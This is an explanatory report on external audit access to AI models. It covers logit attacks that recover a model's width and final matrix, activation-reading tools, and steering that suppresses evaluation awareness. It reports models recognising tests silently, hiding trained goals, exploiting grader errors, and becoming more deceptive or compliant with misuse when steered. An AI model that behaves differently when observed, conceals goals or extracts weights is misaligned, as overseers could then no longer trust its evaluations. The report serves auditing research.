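An agent may sabotage a project over twenty commands, none of them harmful alone. An auditor who already has a transcript of the sabotage can return to the step where it began and compare the log-probability of the command the agent chose with that of a harmless one. Finding that step requires sampling from the model and reading the transcripts, and the comparison applies only to that history of earlier steps.

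### How logits reveal a model's width

Log-probabilities can reveal a model's width, the number of entries in its final hidden vector h, which many developers keep secret. The last operation in a transformer multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to give the logits, z = Wh. Because h has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, the logits can vary in only as many independent ways as h can.

Take a toy model with five tokens and a width of two. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) for tokens A to E. Three prompts that produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5) give these logits:

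| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A user who sees only this table can work out that the third row is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would add a row that is also a combination of the first two. The number of independent rows, called the rank, is two here, which is the width of the model. In a model of width 4,096, the rank would stop growing after 4,096 suitable prompts. Log-probabilities differ from logits by an unknown constant in each row, but subtracting A's value from every entry in the row removes that constant, and in this example the rank is still two.

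Because of rounding errors, real logits don't fit exactly into a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. Researchers therefore compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and count how many there are before they drop almost to zero. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and came within one of the true width on five. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

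An outsider can use the same data to recover WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix. They cannot determine G from the logits, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh for any invertible G, so WG and W can produce identical logits.

### The attacks of 2024

No production interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete logit vectors, so they rebuilt them from the top five log-probabilities. Each query used logit bias to push four new tokens into the top five beside a reference token, and they repeated this across the vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission they tried the method on five of its models:

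| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

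Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000, and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would only inflate the figure. The guess is plausible but much less certain than the confirmed results. OpenAI did not always use a power of two, as babbage-002 has a width of 1,536.

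Carlini and colleagues found the attack ten times cheaper when a user could combine logit bias with log-probabilities, and suggested forbidding the combination. They saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Finlayson and colleagues went further, arguing that developers should keep the interfaces unchanged because the leak helps outsiders hold them accountable. The set of logit vectors a model can produce serves as its signature. In their test with Pythia-70M, a small open model, an output from one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's signature but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. If the logits change while the signature stays the same, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or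 retrained only part of the model. A changed signature suggests that the final layer has changed too. An auditor could use the signature to check whether the model on sale is the one that passed the audit, but only if the public product still returns enough information to compute it.

### Who offers log-probabilities in 2026

The most capable models mostly do not return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept that setting, so they offer no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept it, but an auditor then measures the model without its reasoning, and the results may not hold when reasoning is on.

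A documented feature may also not work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a log-probability for the chosen token but gave a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. One user later found that GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users have since described erratic support. In the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, several users reported losing the feature on Gemini 2.5 models without seeing an announcement. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message saying that the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews do not support log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest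 Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither 3.1 Pro nor 3.6 Flash returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation listed the log-probability field as "ignored", so a request for log-probabilities would return an ordinary reply without them.

Evaluators may negotiate more access than the public gets, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that developers often restrict evaluators to black-box access, which excludes log-probabilities. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers show output logits to sufficiently trusted researchers.

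### Whether the leak matters when an auditor receives it

The risk that a vetted auditor under contract will learn the model's width is a weak reason to withhold log-probabilities. The developer knows who the auditor is and can log every query. Finding the width of ada, the smallest of the five models, took up to two million queries, while the comparison of 0.001 with 0.003 takes two. The developer can also restrict the auditor to one account, so limits on suspicious queries would work better than they do against the public, where an attacker can spread the work over many accounts.

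The developer can also design the interface to prevent this attack. If the interface scores only a fixed list of 20 tokens and does not allow logit bias, the matrix of outputs has only 20 columns. Its rank therefore can't exceed 20, however many prompts the auditor sends, and the width of a large model stays hidden. Those tokens could include "approve", "reject" and the usual openings of a refusal. Complete logit vectors in bulk are more sensitive, because they could also help someone train an imitation of the model.

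Log-probabilities can reveal details of the input as well. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three open vision-language models questions with one-word answers, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple probes on the logits of the first token. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly carried information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the image contained. Probes given more of the top logits could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned.

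This poses little risk when the auditor wrote the whole input, but more if the developer adds a confidential system prompt or the test uses real customers' conversations. It also means that auditors without access to activations could train a probe on the logits to see whether these distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. As with a probe on activations, success would not show that the model uses the distinction.

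## Interfaces that read and change activations

An auditor needs an interface to the model's activations to change something within the forward pass, because prompts, reasoning text and logit biases act from outside it. Read access is enough to train probes and look for directions that represent a concept, but patching, ablation and steering need write access.

### What reading reveals

Reading activations can reveal information that a model's answers conceal. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, trained a model to insert the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions and to deny having a hidden goal. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), the model continues to deny this under aggressive questioning and discloses the goal only when the questioner gives a password. FAR.AI uses the example to argue that auditors should look for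 such goals in a model's internal states.

A probe answers only the question the auditor trained it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into an activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

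error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbalizer's text therefore has to contain the information required to reconstruct the activation. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The verbalizer's explanations can be wrong, and one quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The researchers trust broad themes that recur at several tokens more than specific details.

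An auditor who receives only activations could train a probe but could not build one of these autoencoders the way the researchers did, because both halves start as copies of the model. The developer would have to train and run it for the auditor. Anthropic, where the researchers work, has released trained autoencoders for several open models.

### Counting unspoken awareness

Anthropic has used these explanations to estimate how often its models recognise a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos Preview, it took transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model through simulated scenarios and a grader scores its conduct. It discarded those that openly mentioned testing and read the activation just before each of the model's turns, at the colon after the word "Assistant". It found evaluation awareness on 7.6% of turns, ambiguous signs on 9.4%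 and none on 83.0%.

Apollo Research reports rates of 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for spoken awareness. These add up to 7.3%, slightly less than 7.6%, perhaps because they leave out turns on which both methods found awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a later figure of 16% for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Rate | Model | What it counts | Where the sign of awareness appeared |
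|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | Mythos Preview | Turns in simulated audits | Explanation of an activation before the turn, but not the text |
| 0.8% | Mythos Preview | Turns in simulated audits | Text |
| 0.3% | Mythos Preview | Turns in internal coding sessions | Explanation of an activation before the turn |
| 16% | Opus 4.6 | Transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding | Explanation of at least one of 50 sampled tokens, but never the text |
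| 26% | Opus 4.6 | Problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Explanation of at least one of 50 sampled tokens |
| Under 1% | Opus 4.6 | Real conversations on claude.ai | Explanation of at least one of 50 sampled tokens |

The 16% and 6.5% figures use different units, so the difference between them doesn't show a rise. Counting by conversation would make the Mythos Preview figure considerably higher. Unspoken awareness was absent from 71.3% of conversations, so up to 28.7% had some.

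The 16% also depends on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each token had an independent chance q of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tokens would be 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰, so a q of 0.35% would be enough to produce 16%. False alarms are probably not the main explanation, since the same procedure flagged few real conversations. It also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, but both were about designing evaluations.

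The procedure can also miss evaluation awareness. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than the model expressed in its own text, because it samples only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. The measured rate also depends on the tool, since a probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer on Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

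### Why reading leaves the cause open

In one simulated audit, a user asked Mythos Preview to buy weapons-grade uranium on a darknet marketplace. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer's explanations described a safety evaluation. The model may have refused because it recognised the test, or it may have recognised the test but refused because of proliferation. Even a perfect reading of the activations would fit both accounts. Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in two training episodes. The activations suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would score it, but the researchers did not test whether those thoughts affected its behaviour.

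Fraser-Taliente and colleagues closed this gap in a small experiment on Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd number. Comparing the two prompts showed that the line changed the model's answers, and the verbalizer's output suggested that the model had registered what the line rewarded.

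The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's explanation and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activation at one token, the closing bracket of the code. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than it did after adding a random vector, so the representation at that token influenced the answer.

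Auditors can also use write access to test a tool that reads activations. On six evaluations, steering Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness raised the rate of awareness that the autoencoder measured, and steering away from it lowered the rate. The prompts had not changed, so a tool that detected only the format of a test would have been less likely to show these shifts.

### Deriving a direction for "this is a test"

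To find out whether the model that refused all two hundred requests for help with a cyberattack did so because it recognised a test, the auditor starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a test. As with other steering vectors, the direction dₗ is the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer l.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes four directions of this kind. For the direction called "Testing vs. Conversation", one prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and the other described it as having a conversation. Another direction contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. Fiction and testing overlap, but a model can write a story for a real user, so the two directions may represent different things.

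A poorly matched pair can reverse the conclusion of the audit. Consider a hypothetical model with only two numbers in each activation. The first measures how much the prompt looks like a test, and the second measures how harmful the request is. The model's refusal score is twice the second number and doesn't depend on the first.

If the auditor's test prompts are harmful and the ordinary ones are harmless, the difference is d = (1, 1). Removing that direction from a harmful test prompt, h = (1, 1), leaves (0, 0), and the refusal score falls from 2 to 0. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had refused because it recognised a test. If the prompts in each pair are equally harmful, d = (1, 0). Removing this direction from h leaves (0, 1), and the score stays at 2.

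Careful matching cannot remove an association that the model has learned. If most of the flagrantly harmful requests in its training were tests, the model may represent "harmful" and "test" along nearly the same direction.

The auditor also has to choose a layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model with a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced explanations that mentioned this motive. Explanations from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits that resulted from the motive, but not the motive itself. An auditor with access only to the later layer could have missed the motive.

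### Suppressing the direction

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded each direction at every layer and then subtracted it at every layer during the evaluations. In the notation used here:

hₗ ← hₗ − α·c·dₗ

The constant c sets the scale so that α = 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation vector in the middle layer. Anthropic used α = 0.1, roughly the largest value that kept broken or odd outputs negligible. If those activations had an average length of 50, the subtraction in that layer would have a length of 5.

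Subtraction takes away the same amount whether or not the concept is present. Suppose the component of the activations along a direction averages 6 on test prompts and 2 on ordinary ones. Subtracting 5 moves a typical test prompt to 1, but an ordinary prompt to −3, which may be a value the model never produces by itself. Erasing the component would set both to 0, which may also be unusual. An auditor with finer control could set it to its ordinary value everywhere:

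h ← h + (2 − h·v)v

Here v is the direction scaled to length one. For both kinds of prompt, the activation then has a component of 2 along v, though that value may still be unusual given the rest of the activation.

The model may also restore the information the auditor has suppressed, because the words that suggested a test are still in the prompt. Later layers can recover the information from those words, much as backup components compensate for an ablation. Suppressing the direction at every layer makes this harder, but the model may represent the same idea along other directions.

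The auditor therefore has to check that the model's recognition of the test fell. In the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated remarks by Opus 4.6 about being in an evaluation. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a model that interprets activations, to 50 tokens per transcript. By this measure, unspoken awareness fell substantially but remained fairly common. An auditor who checked only the text would have thought the suppression nearly complete. If misbehaviour stays at zero after partial suppression, the model may still be behaving well because it recognises the test.

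### Controls for the steered run

Suppose suppression makes the model comply with 24 of the 200 cyberattack requests, up from none. Any disturbance of that size might have weakened its refusals, so the auditor repeats the run with random directions of the same length at every layer. If 19 random directions each produce at most 3 compliant answers, general disturbance is a poor explanation. If the test direction were no different from the random ones, it would have had a one in twenty chance of giving the highest count, or one in five with only four random directions.

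Random directions are a limited control, because in a wide model they are nearly perpendicular to the direction for any particular concept. At a width of 10,000, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Shifting activations along a random direction might therefore have little effect on the model's output, even if shifting them along a meaningful but irrelevant direction would change it.

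The controls that Anthropic calls random are meaningful directions derived from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. An auditor could usefully run both this kind of control and truly random directions, and add a direction for a closely related concept such as "this request is harmful". If suppressing that direction has the same effect as suppressing the test-recognition direction, the auditor can't attribute the change to test recognition alone.

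The auditor can also test the intervention on requests that look like real use. If setting the component to its ordinary value makes the model comply with more of these requests too, the intervention has probably changed something besides test recognition. In the reverse experiment, the auditor adds the direction to the model's activations on realistic requests and checks whether refusals increase.

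Finally, the auditor tests whether the steered model is still capable. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on two sets of practical biology questions from the LAB-Bench benchmark, and suppressing evaluation awareness did not significantly change its scores. Anthropic ran this test to look for sandbagging, since a model that had been holding back might score higher once it no longer recognised the test. The similar scores also suggest that steering left the model's knowledge intact, although extra effort could have offset some damage. Multiple-choice questions are weaker evidence of ability on long tasks. A steered agent that fails to sabotage a project may have lost track of what it was doing, so an audit of agents needs an ability test about as long as the tasks in the audit.

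### Results from Claude models

Of the four directions Anthropic tried on Opus 4.6, only "Testing vs. Conversation" had a substantial effect in the automated behavioural audits. Suppressing it made the model say less often that it was being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The steered model behaved worse than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but better than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. It mainly became more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful system prompts. Its deception and its attempts to gain power or preserve itself increased less.

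In more specialised tests, the model almost never blackmailed anyone, sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime, behaved sycophantically or followed instructions to mislead a user, whichever direction it was steered in. These results are only partly reassuring, because the model often still recognised that the blackmail test was an evaluation.

Anthropic offers two possible explanations for the increase in the audits. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than ordinary tests suggest. Alternatively, the model's suspicion that it is being tested may help it recognise misuse, and a real attempt would trigger the same suspicion. In that case, the steered run would exaggerate the danger.

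Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found low but nonzero awareness in their samples of real traffic, which included conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks. The model may therefore treat some real misuse as a test, but probably not most of it. Their measure is too rough to determine how much of the increase would carry over to real use.

Anthropic steered Mythos Preview using activation directions for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing any of the three moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still behaved better than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran this experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, so the results may not hold exactly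 for the final version.

Experiments that suppress evaluation awareness go back at least to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* in 2025, and their results have varied between models. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's review of the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.7. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the review as listing, among Anthropic's main concerns, that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models.

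Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about graders, with only modest effects on behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and its activations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses white-box analysis as one check on whether the alignment assessment is reliable.

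Anthropic chose the directions, strengths and evaluations in its own steering experiments. In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, which both work on AI auditing, asked developers to give outside evaluators access to activations. They also asked for access to steered versions of models wherever a developer uses steering in its own tests.

### What an adequate interface exposes

To repeat Anthropic's audit independently, an external auditor needs to read and write the residual stream at every layer, or at least at a spread of layers to choose from. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, point out that access to individual layers allows steering and several other methods. They associate more comprehensive access with methods that trace a behaviour to particular components and the paths between them. For those methods, the interface would also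 have to expose attention and MLP outputs separately.

The auditor must also be able to choose token positions. The experiment with odd numbers changed a single token, while Anthropic's awareness reading used the colon before each turn. The auditor does not know the positions in generated text in advance, so the interface should accept rules such as "every token of the model's reasoning" or "the last token before each reply".

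Auditors can run most experiments with an interface that can return an activation, store it, average it over a dataset, replace it, add a vector to it, and set its component along a direction to a given value. Gradients would also let them estimate many patching effects at once. The interface should report the length of each change relative to that of the original activation, since a strength of 0.1 is hard to interpret without a scale.

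Size is another reason to keep stored activations with the developer. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 produces about 6.6 billion residual stream values over a 10,000-token transcript. At two bytes each, they take up about 13 gigabytes.

Stored attention results can also spoil an experiment. While generating text, a model normally keeps attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the auditor turns steering on halfway through a conversation, later tokens still draw on unsteered results from the first half. The interface should let the auditor choose whether to recompute those results.

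An agent may make hundreds of model calls in one task, with tool results in between, and the intervention has to apply to every call, including those in which the agent summarises its earlier work or hands part of the task to another copy of the model. Otherwise an unsteered copy could identify the task as a test in a summary that then becomes input to the steered copy. The auditor also needs a log showing where the intervention was active.

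The model version must also stay fixed, because a direction derived from one checkpoint may not have the same meaning in the next. The developer should also disclose any steering it applies, because an auditor who did not know about it could mistake its effects for the model's own behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on those models' release, reports that Anthropic initially announced that in a narrow set of cases it would modify queries and steer the model without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models. After strong criticism, Anthropic switched within 48 hours to visibly handing such requests to an older model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models records a change to its description of these safeguards on 11 June 2026, two days after publication.

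### Steerable endpoints

A developer can offer much simpler access by deriving a steering direction itself and giving the auditor an endpoint (an address for sending requests to the model) with a setting for steering strength. The auditor runs evaluations as usual and receives only text. Apollo Research asks for this kind of steered version.

| | Full read and write interface | Steerable endpoint |
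|---|---|---|
| Prompts behind the direction | Auditor writes them | Developer writes them |
| Layers and positions | Auditor chooses | Developer chooses |
| Strength | Auditor sets it | Auditor sets it |
| Control directions | Auditor makes them | Only if the developer supplies them |
| Check on unspoken awareness | Auditor reads activations during the steered run | Developer's word |
| Evaluation tasks | Auditor chooses | Auditor chooses |

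An endpoint still lets the auditor test the steered model on tasks the developer has never seen. The auditor can also vary the steering strength and watch for a steady change. If the raw chain of thought mentions testing less often as the strength rises, the setting evidently has a relevant effect. But the blackmail results show that such mentions can nearly disappear while unspoken awareness of being tested remains common.

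The auditor has to trust that the direction represents what the developer claims. An honest developer could easily supply a poor one. Three of the four directions for Opus 4.6 had little effect in the audits, and an auditor given only one of those three could have concluded that evaluation awareness hardly mattered. A dishonest developer could pick the direction with the most reassuring result. The auditor must also trust that the endpoint runs the same model as the product and that the steering stays on throughout an agent's task.

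Some of this trust is unnecessary. The developer could offer the test direction, several random directions and several neutral ones as numbered settings, and reveal which is which only after the auditor submits the results. This would keep the auditor's expectations from influencing the scoring, though the developer would still have chosen the directions.

A better arrangement would let the auditor submit the pairs of prompts. The developer's system would compute the direction, apply it at the layers and strength the auditor requested, and return the model's text. The auditor could then derive directions in several ways, add controls, and test how much the conclusion depends on the wording of the pairs, without receiving any activations. To check for unspoken awareness, the auditor would need only one more output, the score of a probe trained on labelled prompts supplied by the auditor.

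Write access carries a risk even when the endpoint returns only text. Anthropic derived directions for refusal and suppressed them in its LAB-Bench test. An auditor who can do the same with any request may get answers that the model would normally refuse to give, so a developer has to guard the endpoint about as carefully as a helpful-only model.

### What returned activations can reveal

Raw activations reveal more than log-probabilities. The model's width, which outsiders needed many queries to infer from logits, is the length of the activation vector. An interface that lists every layer also reveals the model's depth.

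Activations can expose parts of the weights too. From logits alone, an outsider can recover a model's final matrix W only up to an unknown transformation. An auditor who also sees the final hidden vectors does not have that difficulty. For a model of width d, the auditor collects d independent hidden vectors as the columns of a matrix H, and the matching logits as the columns of Z. Then

Z = WH, so W = ZH⁻¹

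The same calculation works for any linear step if the auditor can read both its input and its output. The rest of a layer is not linear, but an outsider with enough inputs and outputs from neighbouring layers could train a model to imitate the computation between them. This is harder if the interface returns activations from only a few widely spaced layers instead of all of them.

Activations also carry information about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations that sometimes contained sentences copied word for word from the context, and that could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implied it. If the developer adds a confidential system prompt, activations at later tokens may disclose some of it. Activations from the model's reasoning could reveal part of a chain of thought that the developer hides from customers.

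The explanations can even reveal a model's training data. For the model with the hidden motive, some explanations named a fictitious Oxford study from its training documents, which were not in the autoencoder's own training data. But the autoencoder had started as a copy of that model, so the name may have come from the copy's weights rather than the activations. The example therefore shows a risk in letting outsiders use such a tool, but it is weaker evidence that raw activations alone carry the same risk.

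Returning probe scores instead of activations greatly reduces what the auditor learns, provided the number of scores is limited. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. An auditor who could choose as many independent sets of weights as the vector has numbers, and apply them all to the same token, could reconstruct the whole vector. That would take 8,192 scores for a model of width 8,192, while a test for evaluation awareness might need one score per turn.

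## Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines

An interface with a fixed set of operations supports only the experiments its designers foresaw. Reading, patching and steering would cover most of the experiments on evaluation awareness in Claude models, but not the one with odd numbers, which needed a second model to turn explanations back into activations. An auditor might also want to suppress the direction for "this is a test" only at tokens where a probe detects it, but couldn't unless the designers had built that option.

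Remote execution removes this limit. The auditor writes a program that runs alongside the model on the developer's machines, and receives only the results. In principle, this gives the auditor what Casper and colleagues called de facto white-box access.

Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines also avoids moving large amounts of data. The residual stream values for each long transcript take up 13 gigabytes. For 200 transcripts, one for each cyberattack request, they would total 2.6 terabytes and take about 12 hours to download at 60 megabytes per second. A program running on the same machines as the model could score each transcript with the auditor's probe and return 200 numbers.

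### One request from start to finish

The main working example is a pair of tools from Northeastern University. NNsight is a programming library for writing experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs them on models it hosts. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with an intervention on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose weights anyone can download). The prompt is "The truth is the", and setting three numbers in layer 16's MLP to 10 makes the model invert its answer, for example from "truth" to "lie".

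The researcher's computer first downloads the names of the model's parts and the shapes of its weights, but not the weights themselves. With this information, the researcher can write an instruction such as "set these three entries of the MLP's input to 10 at the last token". In the 2024 design, NNsight records each instruction without running it and builds an intervention graph, a list of operations with arrows showing which results feed into which. Some arrows carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and others carry altered values back.

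The graph must not contain a loop. A program can't use the output of layer 20 to change the input to layer 10 in the same forward pass, because layer 10 has already run. It can do this over two passes, which NNsight can bundle into a single request. Before sending the request, the researcher can also test the program on their own computer with placeholders that have shapes but no contents. This catches errors such as adding two vectors of different lengths.

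NNsight then converts the graph to a standard text format and sends it to NDIF, which queues it for the right model. When the forward pass reaches layer 16, the server carries out the researcher's operations, inserts the altered values and runs the later layers. It deletes each intermediate value once no remaining operation needs it, and returns only the values that the researcher marked with a save command. The example saves all the logits, but the program could pick the most likely token on the server and return only that token. The same command could save every activation in the model, so the developer of a closed model would have to limit what a program may export.

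### What NDIF offers in 2026

NDIF loads each model once and shares it among its users. An intervention applies only to the forward pass of its own request, so it does not affect other users' results. In a 2024 load test with up to 100 simultaneous users, the server handled requests one after another, and the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. The wait is tolerable when each request takes a fraction of a second, but an agent task lasting hours would delay everyone behind it. An auditor testing agents would therefore need a reserved copy of the model.

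Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with loading the same model on a dedicated machine. They timed activation patching on a batch of 32 short prompts:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, dedicated machine | Llama 3.1 8B, NDIF | Llama 3.1 70B, dedicated machine | Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model ready | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Patching one batch | 0.3 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

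With the larger model, NDIF starts about 43 seconds sooner than the dedicated machine but takes about 0.4 seconds longer on each batch, so the dedicated machine catches up after roughly a hundred batches. For an auditor of a closed model, who has no local copy, the useful finding is that working remotely added less than a second per batch.

The system can compute gradients and lets researchers alter them during the backward pass. It also supports some training. A researcher can train a probe or a LoRA adapter on the server. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In one example, the server creates an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model and returns it to the researcher after training. A session can hold a whole training loop, so the researcher doesn't have to send a request for every step.

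In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) as "warm". Presumably, hot models are already in memory and warm ones must be loaded first. The service had one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four older A40 chips each. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fills 810 of the roughly 1,130 gigabytes on the H200 machine, which leaves too little room for DeepSeek R1. Users can also request other models and, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, checkpoints. Access is free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

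All of these are open-weight models, and the four listed date from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, so NDIF shows that the method works, but auditors cannot use NDIF to audit those models.

### Whether a closed developer offers the same

No developer of closed models appears to have offered outsiders a comparable service. In *The Fabric*, NDIF contrasts its service with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose users can neither observe nor change the models' internal computation.

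*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of this kind that Anthropic built for its own interpretability research. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Garçon lets researchers inspect and customise large models on a remote cluster by running arbitrary code. Anthropic employees could therefore run this kind of experiment in 2021. Outsiders lack permission and a version of such a tool that is safe to give them.

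The closest public steps toward running an auditor's code on a developer's machines come from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with confidential data. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that tested whether an evaluator and a developer could keep their material confidential from each other. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes what OpenMined calls the first such evaluation, which it has since run with its PySyft software. NIST, the US standards institute, plans to use PySyft for evaluations that satisfy developers' security requirements. These projects address an obstacle to remote execution, but an evaluator who can run a secret set of questions may still lack the write access needed to change the model's activations.

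Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to adopt their approach while keeping the weights secret. Bau Lab, the research group behind NDIF, presents it as a middle way between closed models, which concentrate knowledge in a few companies, and open models, where nobody may be accountable for harms. The feasibility claim is plausible, but NDIF would need changes first. Its safeguards mainly stop users from interfering with one another, and they let users work with a copy of the model's parameters. This access is harmless when the weights are public, but a closed developer would have to block it. The description that NNsight downloads would also reveal the model's width, depth and layer types. A developer could replace it with a simplified map that lists only layers and positions, and keep vectors on the server so the auditor doesn't need to know their length.

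### Engineering obstacles at a frontier developer

Serving software is optimized for speed in ways that make interventions harder to run. A serving engine combines tokens from many users' requests into one forward pass, so the auditor's code has to find the rows that belong to the auditor's request and leave the others alone. Engines also merge several steps of the computation into one, so a value the auditor wants to read may never exist separately in memory.

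*vLLM-Lens* (2026) describes one solution, a plugin for vLLM, a widely used open serving engine, released through a UK government code repository. The plugin tracks which tokens belong to which request and applies steering only to the intended request's tokens. Its developers generated 1,000 responses with an older 30-billion-parameter model while saving one layer's activations at every token. This took about 20% longer than running vLLM without the plugin. The ordinary research library was 8.1 times slower than the plugin, and the version of NNsight for vLLM was 10.6 times slower. In a provisional test, a newer NNsight version matched the plugin's speed on one chip but was still 1.9 times slower on four. The developers ran these tests on the cluster for which they had optimised their own tool, so the ratios may overstate its advantage. Still, the 20% figure suggests that a fast engine can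 save activations without becoming much slower.

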